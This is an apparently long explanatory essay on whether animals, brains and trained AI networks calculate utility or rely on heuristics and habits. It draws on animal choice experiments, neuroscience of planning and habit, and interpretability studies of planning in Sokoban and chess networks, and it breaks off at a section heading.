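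He proposes a rule for creatures without such a memory: stay with an option if the latest result was good enough, and otherwise switch. He points out that a creature with this rule may go on switching forever, but the loss can be small. If the forager treats any food as good enough, it will spend four days in five at the seeds, because it leaves the seeds after one day in ten and the berries after four in ten. Its average utility is 6.96, compared with 7.2 for a forager that always goes to the seeds. Selection would favour keeping a tally only if the memory it needs used up less than about 3% of the benefit from the forager's food.

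Robson also argues that utilities save resources in the brain. With 100 foods there are 4,950 possible pairs, and inheriting the right choice for each pair would take far more resources than inheriting 100 utilities. Vromen replies that there is no reason to think fixed behaviour would be organised by pairs. He adds that Robson counts only the effort of having the ability to compare utilities, and leaves out the effort of comparing them each time an animal chooses.

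The models compare flexible maximisers with automatons that can't learn, and Vromen sees no evidence that our ancestors competed with them. Many psychologists favour a third possibility, in which the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, each responding to its own kind of situation. A set of fixed rules such as "in conditions of type A do X, in conditions of type B do Y" can also produce flexible behaviour. In such a mind, emotion and thought mix at every stage, instead of emotion setting the goals and reason finding the means. Vromen accepts that a general reasoner might do better where most problems are new, so the disagreement is partly about how often our ancestors met new problems.

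These objections weaken the case for the explicit reading more than the case for the as-if reading. Robson's converse applies to any successful rule, including a bundle of specialised mechanisms. As Vromen also observes, it therefore can't show that people have utility functions in their heads. Robson and Robalino now rely on neuroscience for that claim, arguing that utility exists as measurable brain activity that drives choice.

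### Do animals choose consistently?

According to Birch, population geneticists tend to doubt that natural selection maximises fitness, but the view that organisms behave as if they were trying to maximise it remains common elsewhere in biology. One way to test this view is to check whether animals choose consistently. If an animal assigns a fixed value to each option, adding a poor third option should not change which of the first two it prefers.

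Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002), in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, found that when they added a relatively unattractive option, both species shifted towards whichever of the original two was more similar to it. The jays even chose the more similar option more often in absolute terms, although they now had three options instead of two. People do the same when a shop displays an overpriced product next to a similar, cheaper one.

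The effect does not always appear. Bateson (2002) found that starlings had no preference cycles and never chose an option more often when another was added, although a third option did strengthen their preference for their favourite over their second choice. In *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (2002), seven birds did choose one of the original options more often after a third was added. In *No evidence of a decoy effect in bees*, Armand (2026) found no such effect when the extra flowers contained no reward.

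Some of these results may reflect how researchers train animals. An experimenter can describe the options to a person, but an animal has to try them, which can leave it hungrier or better fed. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) argue in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* that such differences can make animals' choices look irrational. An animal that has just spent an hour with poor food may choose differently from one that hasn't, even if both have the same utility function.

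Inconsistent choices between foods can also maximise fitness. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) models an animal whose unchosen options still affect what it can expect in the future, because they may insure it against a run of bad luck. The following example, with three patches, shows how this can lead to a cycle of preferences.

Suppose a forager has two days left before the breeding season and will find the same patches on both days. Berries still yield 100 calories with 60% probability, seeds still yield 50 with 90% probability, and roots always yield 48. The forager dies if it finds nothing on either day, and surviving is worth as much to its fitness as 500 calories. The table gives the value of each first choice, assuming the forager makes the best choice on the second day.

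| Patches available | Value of each first choice | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds and berries | seeds 598.5, berries 594 | seeds |
| Berries and roots | berries 615.2, roots 608 | berries |
| Roots and seeds | roots 596, seeds 593 | roots |

The forager prefers seeds to berries, berries to roots, and roots to seeds. It can risk choosing berries when it has roots to fall back on, but not when its only fallback is the less certain seeds. Its preferences are circular, although each choice maximises its fitness exactly. A later model by McNamara, Trimmer and Houston reaches a similar result because different foods take different lengths of time to handle. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares this to a small property developer who renovates one house at a time. The better choice between houses A and B can depend on whether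 house C may come up for sale, because A and B take different lengths of time to finish.

Consistent choices are no better as evidence of calculation. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, worms with only 302 neurons chose between different amounts of two foods as if they were maximising a utility function. Yet in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, at particular doses, worms of the same species preferred one odour to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. This cycle arose from how single sensory neurons respond.

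Even a high rate of consistent choice may be not far above chance. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, 36 of 40 female fish ranked three males without a cycle, but about 30 would have done so if they had chosen at random. Monkeys in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* chose more consistently when they were hungry. This counts against the idea that affect only disturbs orderly choice. It also fits the argument that selection acts most strongly on the decisions that matter most, since a full monkey loses little by picking the wrong fruit.

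### Would the same limits bind an advanced AI?

In these models, proxies are useful because individuals have little information and limited ability to plan. An advanced AI might be free of some of those limits. Many copies could pool their experience, which would solve the problem of small samples. In Robson and Robalino's example, an individual that tries each option once chooses wrongly a third of the time, but one that tries each option 25 times errs less than 1% of the time. An AI can also read about nutrition or the frequency of famines instead of relying on inherited tastes, and it can learn about deadly dangers from what happened to others. Samuelson and Swinkels's result implies that an AI that knew enough would do best with a utility function that covered only the final objective.

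An AI would still face other limits. Results that take decades to appear provide few lessons, even to many copies of an AI, because the copies may all be observing the same events. More computing power lets a planner look further ahead, but in most real situations it still has to stop somewhere and evaluate the position it has reached, as Deep Blue did. The planner in the corridors failed because its model left out something important and it had no way to detect the omission. A more capable AI would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but these models don't show how few it would have to make before an explicit objective outperformed well-chosen proxies.

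An AI could also treat its proxies as estimates of what serves its goal, without wanting them for their own sake. A person who learns that sugar has become harmful still likes it, because the liking does not depend on beliefs about its effects. A planner that treats sugar only as a means to an end will stop pursuing it once the evidence changes.

Selection would be slow to remove the last proxies that an AI wants for their own sake. Suppose that an AI judges its options perfectly but has a leftover taste of strength y for one kind of action, and that the true difference between accepting and rejecting is equally likely to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. The taste changes its decision only when the options are less than y apart, so the average loss per decision is y²/2. A taste of 0.1 loses it 0.005 per decision, while a taste of 0.01 loses it only 0.00005, so selection against the weaker taste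 is a hundred times weaker.

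## When do reflexes and habits do better than calculation?

Even an AI that judged its options perfectly would need time and energy to judge them. For the foragers, such costs decided the contest: a planner that spent five calories a day on planning beat the reflex forager only if the berries failed in more than one year in three. One can therefore treat the method of deciding as a choice in its own right, and give each method a score:

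value of a method = expected utility of the actions it picks − cost of the time and energy it uses to pick them.

Mistakes lower the first term because they lead to worse actions. Computer scientists call a system boundedly optimal if it runs the highest-scoring program its hardware allows. That program may plan, react, or do both.

### Which design suits which world?

Omohundro's later work takes the required computation into account. *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013) gives a formula for a fully rational agent, which considers everything it might sense after every sequence of actions it might take. A straightforward calculation takes on the order of N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ steps, where S is the number of possible sensations, A is the number of possible actions and N is the number of moves to plan. For ten sensations, four actions and 20 moves, that is about 2 × 10³³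 steps, which would take about 70 million years on a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second.

Omohundro therefore imagines a fully rational designer who must build the best possible agent from limited computing power. The best design changes as the limit rises. His slides on the subject pair each of the early designs with a simple world.

| Design | What the agent does | World that suits it |
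|---|---|---|
| Constant action | Always moves left | Food at the left end of a line, a shock at the right |
| Stimulus-response | Moves towards the centre from wherever it senses it is | Food in the middle of a grid, shocks around the edge |
| Simple learning | Tries two levers, then keeps to the one that seems better | Each lever pays out with an unknown probability |
| Deliberation | Finds out which world it is in, then reasons from a model of it | Many complicated worlds are possible, too many to store a response for every situation |

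As computing power increases further, systems that manage their own thinking appear, followed by systems that redesign themselves and finally by fully rational ones. Omohundro lists boredom and curiosity among the ways a system might manage its thinking, so even the advanced designs may contain something like affect.

Extra computing power usually brings diminishing gains, and a designer should stop adding it when the drawbacks of another unit outweigh the benefits, which happens sooner in a simple world. One of Omohundro's examples is the bacterium *E. coli*, which has only 4,377 genes and no nervous system, yet lives in our guts in its billions. The ranking thus predicts full calculation only where computing power is plentiful and the surroundings are complicated, and reflexes everywhere else. Bacteria have stayed near the bottom of the ranking for billions of years, although Omohundro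 expects weaker systems with goals to acquire more resources and so move up.

Omohundro's best example in favour of calculation is Iron Dome, the Israeli missile-defence system. Each interception uses two missiles that cost $50,000 each, and the incoming rocket may be heading for an empty field, so the control system should fire only if the expected harm prevented exceeds $100,000. Designers have a strong incentive to get this right, and a computer can do the calculation before the rocket lands. But designers could also do much of the calculation beforehand by marking the areas worth defending on a map. The system would then only need to predict where the rocket will land and check the map, which is close to a reflex.

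### Should an animal flee before it looks?

An animal hears a rustle in the grass, which may be a predator or the wind. Fleeing costs it 1 unit of energy and lost feeding time. Checking first is free, but if a predator is there, the delay brings a 2% chance of an injury that costs 1,000 units. An animal that checks and sees a predator must also flee, so each predator costs it 0.02 × 1,000 + 1 = 21 units on average. If predators cause a share q of rustles, the two methods cost, per rustle,

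fleeing every time: 1
checking first: 21q.

The reflex does better than checking if predators cause more than 1 in 21 rustles. If they cause 1 in 10, nine out of ten flights are false alarms, but checking would lead to an average loss of 2.1 units per rustle, more than twice the loss from the reflex. If they cause only 1 in 100, the average loss from checking is 0.21 units, and most of the effort of fleeing by reflex is wasted.

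A calculating animal could reach the same conclusion, but it would have to do so before the rustle, because calculating afterwards would cause the same delay that makes checking dangerous. When the rustle came, it would do best to run without thinking. Calculation is also useful for deciding when the reflex should operate. Suppose half the rustles come from long grass, where predators cause 1 in 10, and half from open ground, where they cause 1 in 100. The average loss per rustle is 1 unit if the animal always flees, about 1.16 if it always checks, and about 0.61 if it flees in the long grass and checks in the open. Switching between fleeing and checking need not involve calculation either, since a state such as fear could trigger the switch.

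### How does the brain choose between planning and habit?

Rats switch between planning and habit in a way that fits this reasoning. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) collects experiments that used the test described earlier, in which researchers reduce the value of a food and see whether the rat still works for it. Moderately trained rats press the lever less. After long training they go on pressing, unless the task offers two different actions for two different foods, in which case they still work less for the food that lost value. There is weaker evidence that even after long training, rats also make fewer entries into the food tray, the last step before eating, when the food has lost value.

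Damage to particular brain areas can remove either habitual or goal-directed control. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum keep adjusting their behavior to the food's value however long they train. Rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex act out of habit after only moderate training.

Daw and colleagues explain this pattern by supposing that each system estimates how good an action is and how uncertain that estimate is, and that the more certain system takes control. Planning makes better use of limited experience, because one new fact about the task immediately changes the estimates for every action it affects. But each step of the search through future possibilities adds some error. A stored value requires no search but takes more experience to become accurate.

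A simplified version with invented numbers reproduces the main findings. Let the uncertainty of a stored value be 1/n after n trials, and let the uncertainty of a plan be 0.2/n plus 0.005 for each step of search. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, so planning is more reliable as long as

0.2/n + 0.01 < 1/n,

which holds for fewer than 80 trials. For entering the food tray, one step from the food, planning stays ahead until trial 160. Now suppose the task may change, so that only the last 100 trials are any guide to it. Lever-pressing still becomes a habit after 80 trials, but entering the tray never does. If the rat divides its trials equally between two actions, it has at most 50 useful trials of each, and so continues to plan both.

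In this theory, habit and planning serve the same ends. Daw and colleagues contrast it with accounts in which an impulsive or emotional system interferes with a rational one. They say the brain needs two systems only because the full calculation is intractable. Omohundro likewise says that unlimited computing power would remove the need for habits. An agent can also combine the two systems by searching a few steps ahead and then using stored values for the positions it reaches, as Deep Blue did.

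The behavioural test is imperfect evidence of habit. *Hierarchical Action Control* points out that an animal may fail to respond to a food's lower value because it recalls what it knows inaccurately or fails to act on it. Showing that a habit has taken over requires positive evidence of the habit as well as evidence that the animal is not planning.

### Do neurons calculate the value of options?

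Economists who argue that people have real utility functions in their heads, such as Robson and Robalino, cite brain activity that seems to represent value. Much of this evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded neurons there while monkeys chose between juices. Some neurons' firing varied with how much an offered or chosen juice was worth to the monkey, regardless of which side it was on or how the monkey moved to choose it.

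*Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) reports later experiments that went beyond correlation by electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys. A weak current increased the value of individual offers to the monkeys and shifted their choices predictably, while a strong current made their choices more erratic. These results suggest that the region plays some part in choosing.

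Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that neurons in this region put options on a common scale. In a 1999 experiment, neurons responded weakly to an option paired with a better one and strongly to the same option paired with a worse one. This activity seems to reflect which option the monkey prefers more than how much each is worth. Most neurons in the region show no relation to value at all, and some fire less as value rises, so the activity might instead identify which juice is on offer. As a stricter test, Hayden and Niv propose showing two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together for the first time. If the neurons represent amounts of value, this should produce about the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of nobody who had tried this.

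In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) recorded 322 neurons in two monkeys choosing between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the chance of getting them. A monkey that calculated expected utility would combine the two into one value for each drink. At any moment, about 10% of the neurons represented both attributes of the chosen drink in this way, and almost none did so for the rejected drink. Between 20% and 30% represented a single attribute. The monkeys seemed to choose at least partly by comparing sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability. They chose less accurately when the display made those comparisons harder, but not when it made sweetness and probability harder to combine.

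An agent can also learn to choose well without storing values for its actions. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. One kind of learning program keeps a tendency to take each action, strengthens it when the results are better than expected and weakens it when they are worse. It may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It chooses perfectly, but the numbers don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

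People sometimes make mistakes that fit this account. In an experiment that Hayden and Niv describe, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. They then chose between the less rewarding option from the first pair and the less punishing option from the second. They tended to choose the punishing option, which had been the right choice in its pair. Someone who had stored a value for each option would have chosen the rewarding one.

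Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that these learning programs still use value while they learn, because they strengthen or weaken tendencies according to a single total of reward. Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022) similarly found that value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats guided learning rather than choice. If so, brains represent value but may not use it when making a practised choice. Such a choice would not involve explicit calculation of utility, because the animal compares no outcomes when it acts.

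### What chooses the method?

Sripada also argues that people weigh value when choosing how to decide. People rely more on planning when accurate choices bring larger rewards, but not in tasks where planning doesn't improve accuracy. A simple rule such as "think harder when more is at stake" would not produce that difference. In *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, people shifted towards more demanding planning when their stored estimates became unreliable. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* applies the same idea to chess, treating each further step of thought as an action worth taking if it is likely to lead to a better move.

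This seems to start a regress, because comparing methods takes calculation, and the agent must then decide how much of that to do. Doyle (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, suggests one way to stop it. An agent can choose general rules for its own reasoning, which then operate automatically. If choosing a rule takes 100 units of calculation and the rule saves 1 unit each time, the savings equal the initial calculation after 100 uses. Doyle also considered the power of fixed rules one of the major discoveries of artificial intelligence up to that time, because programs built from them had done reasoning that people had assumed required thought.

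An agent may shift from planning to habit without comparing the two. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes a model that adds 1 to a counter whenever it repeats an action in a given task, which makes it more likely to take that action again. The model relies on expected rewards at first and on repetition later, so an observer might conclude that it was weighing the benefits of planning against the effort it takes. Learning or natural selection could produce such a mechanism because it usually gives good results, and the agent would then be boundedly optimal without calculating the value of its thinking.

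### Can a rule that ignores information predict better?

So far, reflexes and habits have won by being quicker or cheaper. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, make a stronger claim for heuristics, which is that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, connect this to a standard result in statistics. Leaving aside unpredictable noise, the average squared error of a prediction is

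bias² + variance.

Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions from many separate samples of data. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. A flexible model has less bias than a crude rule but more variance, because it also fits chance patterns in the sample.

Suppose a forager wants to predict the average yield of one of ten patches. Each patch's yield varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 50 calories, and this patch's true average is 10 calories above the average of the ten. The forager can base its prediction on its visits to this patch alone, or it can ignore the differences between patches and use the average of its visits to all ten patches.

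| Visits to each patch | Squared error using this patch's record | Squared error using the average of all patches |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 150 |
| 25 | 100 | 110 |
| 100 | 25 | 102.5 |

The crude rule is better for up to 22 visits, although it is certain to be wrong about how this patch differs from the others. After that, its bias adds more error than its low variance avoids.

Tests on real data show a similar reversal. Take-the-best is a heuristic for judging which of two things is larger, such as two cities. A person using it checks one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and bases the judgment on the first clue that distinguishes the two. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) compared a version of this rule with logistic regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues. The take-the-best version did better on three of four datasets.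 On the fourth, a large dataset on cars' fuel consumption, logistic regression did better except with the smallest training sample.

The amount of data can also affect which agent is most confident. *Competing Models* (2019) compares agents who see the same data but use models of different sizes. With little data, the agent who expects the smallest error uses a model simpler than the truth, but with a lot of data the result reverses. A market that gave its business to the most confident forecaster would therefore favour simple models in new industries and larger models as data accumulated.

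A better calculation can often beat both the crude rule and the flexible model. After 25 visits to each patch, a forager that gave equal weight to this patch's record and the overall average would have a squared error of about 58, compared with 100 and 110 for the separate methods. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) argues that bias is useful only as a means of reducing variance, so a model with equally low variance and less bias would be preferable. But to choose the right weights, the forager needs some way of knowing roughly how much patches differ. Similarly, take-the-best needs some way of ranking clues by reliability.

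The heuristic's advantage also lasts longer when the environment changes. If the patches change so often that only the last 20 visits to each are informative, the forager never collects enough data for its detailed record to beat the heuristic.

More thinking can make AI systems less accurate too. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) reports 7,875 trials in which seven AI models reasoned at assigned lengths. On questions without a settled answer, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points. Computing power was available in these trials, so a shortage of it does not explain the drop. The paper's theory predicts that the less sure an agent is how far to trust its existing beliefs, the fewer clues it should use.

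### What if computing becomes cheaper for everyone?

Computing that uses less energy helps most with decisions where energy is the main drawback of calculating. If the calculating forager used one calorie a day on planning instead of five, it would beat the reflex forager when the berries failed in more than one year in fifteen, rather than more than one in three. If the berries never failed, the forager would gain nothing from planning, however little energy planning took.

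Time is different because the time available often depends on a rival. Suppose the chance of injury in the predator example is proportional to the animal's checking time divided by the predator's strike time. If the animal learns to check twice as fast, the chance falls from 2% to 1%, and the reflex is better only when predators cause more than 1 in 11 rustles. If only the predator becomes twice as fast, the chance rises to 4%, and the reflex is better when predators cause more than 1 in 41. If both become twice as fast, the threshold returns to 1 in 21, so the reflex is better in the same cases as before, even though both sides now compute more.

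Rivals can also use faster computing to study an agent's reflexes. Suppose predators cause 1 in 10 rustles, so the animal runs from every rustle, and a thief learns to scare it away from its food by shaking the grass. Once the thief adds more than 11 false rustles to every 10 natural ones, predators cause fewer than 1 in 21, and the animal would do better to check before running. Selection therefore favours reflexes when a rival is fast, but it favours calculation or a reflex that is harder to trigger when a rival can work out how to exploit the existing one.

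People act on goals as well as habits, even under severe time pressure. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, people had 600 milliseconds to respond in a task where a practised sequence of actions sometimes conflicted with their goal. The habit's influence grew with repetition, but at least half of the participants appeared to adjust how much they relied on the habit according to whether it served the goal.

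Cheaper computing also makes it easier to build good reflexes. An AI with time to spare could simulate millions of situations, work out the best response to each kind, and store the results for later. Such an AI would calculate far more than any animal, but it might still act from reflex whenever a rival left it no time to calculate.

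## Do networks trained by reward learn to plan or learn shortcuts?

An AI can decide to act from reflex by working out good reflexes in advance and storing them. Neural networks trained by reward acquire their methods less deliberately, because training simply makes rewarded actions more likely.

Suppose a network has a single adjustable number, θ, and goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). If θ starts at 0, the network goes left half the time. One simple training rule responds to each move to the left by adding

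step size × reward × (1 − probability of going left)

to θ. With a step size of 1 and a reward of 1, one success raises θ to 0.5 and the probability of going left to 62%. The rule gives the same result whether the network went left because it predicted food there or because the left wall was red.

Training therefore selects only for results, whatever method produces them. The method still matters indirectly, because some methods are easier to learn than others when a network has limited size and limited time for each move, and training changes it in small steps.

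### The 2019 predictions

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training would produce a network that itself searches for good actions. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. This definition is close to the explicit reading, and a trained network may or may not meet it, whatever its score in training.

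Their main argument is that varied tasks favour search. Training can put its effort into tuning a response to each kind of situation, or into building a search procedure that works in all of them. Let P be the total training effort, N the number of situations that need different responses, x the amount of search the network does on the spot, and f(x) the training effort it takes to build that much search. The effort that benefits each situation is then

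(P − f(x))/N + x.

The table shows the best choice of x for invented values, with P = 10,000 and f(x) = x².

| Number of situations | Best amount of search | Effort per situation with that search | Effort per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

With ten situations, search is hardly worth building. With a thousand, training should put everything into it.

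Search can also be a compact way to store complicated behaviour. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more room than a general procedure for finding paths, so pressure towards small programs favours search even if the network only encounters one maze. Memory helps too, because a network that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a search. A penalty on computing time favours stored responses instead. Search may also be hard to reach through small improvements if a partial search procedure works no better than none.

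Hubinger and colleagues thought that many networks of the time were bundles of finely tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computing power to train a network than to run it. They expected games such as chess to be different. They argued that if ordinary reinforcement learning could produce a strong chess player without built-in search, the network would plausibly have to learn something like search. Their arguments were theoretical, and they gave no trained network as an example.

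### Plans inside a puzzle-solving network

The best evidence that networks trained by reward can learn to plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make the level unsolvable. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every Sokoban puzzle.

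In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays Sokoban well without a built-in model of the game or built-in search. It runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state from one move to the next. It plays better when given extra time before its first move. This suggests planning, but a complicated set of heuristics might produce the same behaviour.

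Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of this design after 250 million moves of training to check whether it formed plans, evaluated them and acted on them.

Each layer of the network holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from these numbers which way, if any, a box would next leave the square. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it. Both kinds were far more accurate than probes trained only on the visible board. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

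The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. It also revised its routes when the researchers made walls appear or disappear during a level, which had not happened in training.

A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares along the short route and the pattern for the long route's first step to the square where it begins. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of tests, depending on the layer they altered. The same method made the agent move a box along the long route in 56% to 81% of tests. Random patterns of similar strength worked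 in about 30% of tests for the agent's route and at most 32% for boxes.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read much of the network's plan without probes. The network's activity consists of 96 channels, each a map with one number per square. In 59 of them, called path channels, the numbers show where a box or the agent will go. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will move right. When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous move, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The difference in the number of channels erased explains only part of this gap, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%.

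They also worked out how the network builds its routes. Fixed connections copy activity from each square to the next one in the channel's direction, so a route lengthens with every pass. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along the route and deletes its last few steps so an alternative can grow. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but after the researchers strengthened the route-building connections by a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level.

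### What did extra thinking time gain?

Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers. Its plans became more accurate over those passes. In an earlier test, showing the network the first board ten times raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), part of the gain comes from avoiding a hasty first push that makes the level unsolvable. In one level, waiting six moves prevented this mistake.

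The network's ability to benefit from waiting developed together with its plans. Bush and colleagues examined the network every million moves during the first 50 million moves of training. The more accurately its plans could be decoded with probes, the more additional levels it solved when it had time to wait.

Later in training, the benefit of forced waiting levelled off on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. The 2024 paper suggests that the network had learned when to pause on its own. It often stands still for a few moves before acting, and its plan changes faster than usual during these pauses. It learned to pause even though every move, including standing still, reduces its reward by 0.1 points.

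### Does the network calculate utility?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is an optimiser in Hubinger's sense, with a learned measure of value. Targets add positive activity to the routes that lead to them, obstacles add negative activity, and the network follows the stronger route. It therefore represents something like a goal, predicts where pushes will lead, and compares the alternatives, which is more than the as-if reading requires.

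But the comparison leaves out part of the objective. The agent loses 0.1 points per move, so a route of six moves is worth 0.4 points more than a route of ten. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels do not record this difference. The network usually takes the shorter route because routes grow only a few squares at a time, so the shorter one tends to connect first. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. The network also has fixed tendencies unrelated to reward, such as continuing straight ahead unless something is in the way.

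The network therefore plans, but something like a reflex handles part of its objective. We can't tell from Sokoban whether the network would weigh outcomes by their probabilities, as an expected-utility maximiser must, because every push has exactly one result. Agents that don't look ahead also do badly at the puzzle, so it is a favourable place to find planning. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether this holds for networks and environments in general.

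### Chess without search

A network can play chess very well without trying out sequences of moves, even though chess also seems to demand planning. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches ahead, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They trained networks to reproduce these estimates. To play, a network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate.

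In fast online games against people, the largest network earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895, but its rating against other programs was only 2299. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost as many as the chess program AlphaZero solved using search. Memorizing positions can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training.

Ruoss's network learned by imitating a program that searches, not from reward. The same paper tested two systems trained by reward, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with and without their usual search. The table gives their ratings in a tournament between the programs. "Move network" means choosing the move the network ranks highest, and "value network" means choosing by the network's estimate of who is winning.

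| System | Move network only | Value network only | With search (400 simulations a move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela without search outplayed AlphaZero's networks by a wide margin, so a better network can replace a lot of search. Search still raised Leela's rating by 440 points over its value network, enough to expect about 93% of the points in a match.

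The network that imitates Stockfish also has a weakness one would expect in a player without a plan. In one game it could force checkmate in three moves, but it chose a move that led to checkmate in five because its estimated chance of winning was 100% for both. On the next turn it might switch to a different way of winning, since it has no record of its earlier moves. Small risks of a mistake then add up, and the network sometimes drew or lost games it had nearly won. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them looked almost certain to win.

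"Without search" here means that no program outside the network tries out moves, though the network may still look ahead internally. Ruoss and colleagues point out that successive layers could carry out successive steps of a search. Among smaller networks that all had the same number of parameters, accuracy on puzzles rose from 55% with two layers to 81% with sixteen, and then stopped rising. Internal search could explain the rise, but deeper networks might also be better at recognising patterns.

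Leela provides more direct evidence. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found signs of learned look-ahead inside a chess network. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) identifies that network as an older version of the team's own. So the 2019 guess that strong chess would require internal search is neither refuted nor established. A network may look ahead in some positions and rely on stored judgment in most.

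*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between activity in a language model that a probe can use to predict the model's later output and activity that shapes that output. Researchers test for the second kind by replacing part of the model's activity and checking whether what it writes changes. The paper finds that whether a model has this second kind depends on its specific size and design, and that having activity that predicts the output well does not guarantee it. A probe's success alone would therefore overstate how much these models plan.

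### When does reward make thinking pay?

Language models can also plan by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, these steps bring no reward themselves and delay it. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, ask why training would reinforce them.

In their model, an agent can act on the world or take a "thought action", which changes only its own internal state. Each step of delay multiplies the value of later reward by a discount, such as 0.9. They prove that training will switch an agent from acting to thinking only if the agent already behaves better in the state the thought leads to.

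Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1 if it answers now and a 90% chance if it first thinks for one step, and each step of delay multiplies the reward's value by 0.9. Thinking is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 0.5 for answering now, so training favours thinking. A second step would not help, because even certain success would be worth only 0.9 after the delay, no more than answering after the first step. If training raised the agent's success without thinking above 81%, even the first step would lower its expected reward.

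Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with an agent in a corridor of ten squares. The agent walks away from the goal in one internal state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, it has learned to switch states before it moves, which counts as thinking in their model. After four rounds, it walks straight to the goal from nearby squares but still thinks first when it is far away. After ten rounds, it never thinks. They prove that the best possible policy in their model never thinks either, because it takes the right action immediately in every situation.

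This resembles the shift from planning to habit in rats, but the thoughts in the model need not involve planning. In a second experiment, an agent in a 5 × 5 grid had learned to walk to one corner after signal A and to the opposite corner after signal B. Its new task was to visit both corners. An agent that could produce the signals itself, as a form of thinking, learned the task much faster than one that could not. It produced A, which triggered its habit of walking to the first corner, and then B, which triggered its habit of walking to the second.

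Hanna and Corrado also checked whether language models meet their condition for thinking to emerge. They gave eleven models 1,000 sums of five four-digit numbers, with and without the partial sums written out. Every model was more accurate with the partial sums. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 5% to 96%, and Llama-2-7b from 0% to 49%. But they supplied the correct partial sums, so the models had only one addition left. The test shows that useful intermediate steps raise accuracy, but it doesn't measure how often these models would have produced such steps themselves.

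### Has unwritten reasoning become habit?
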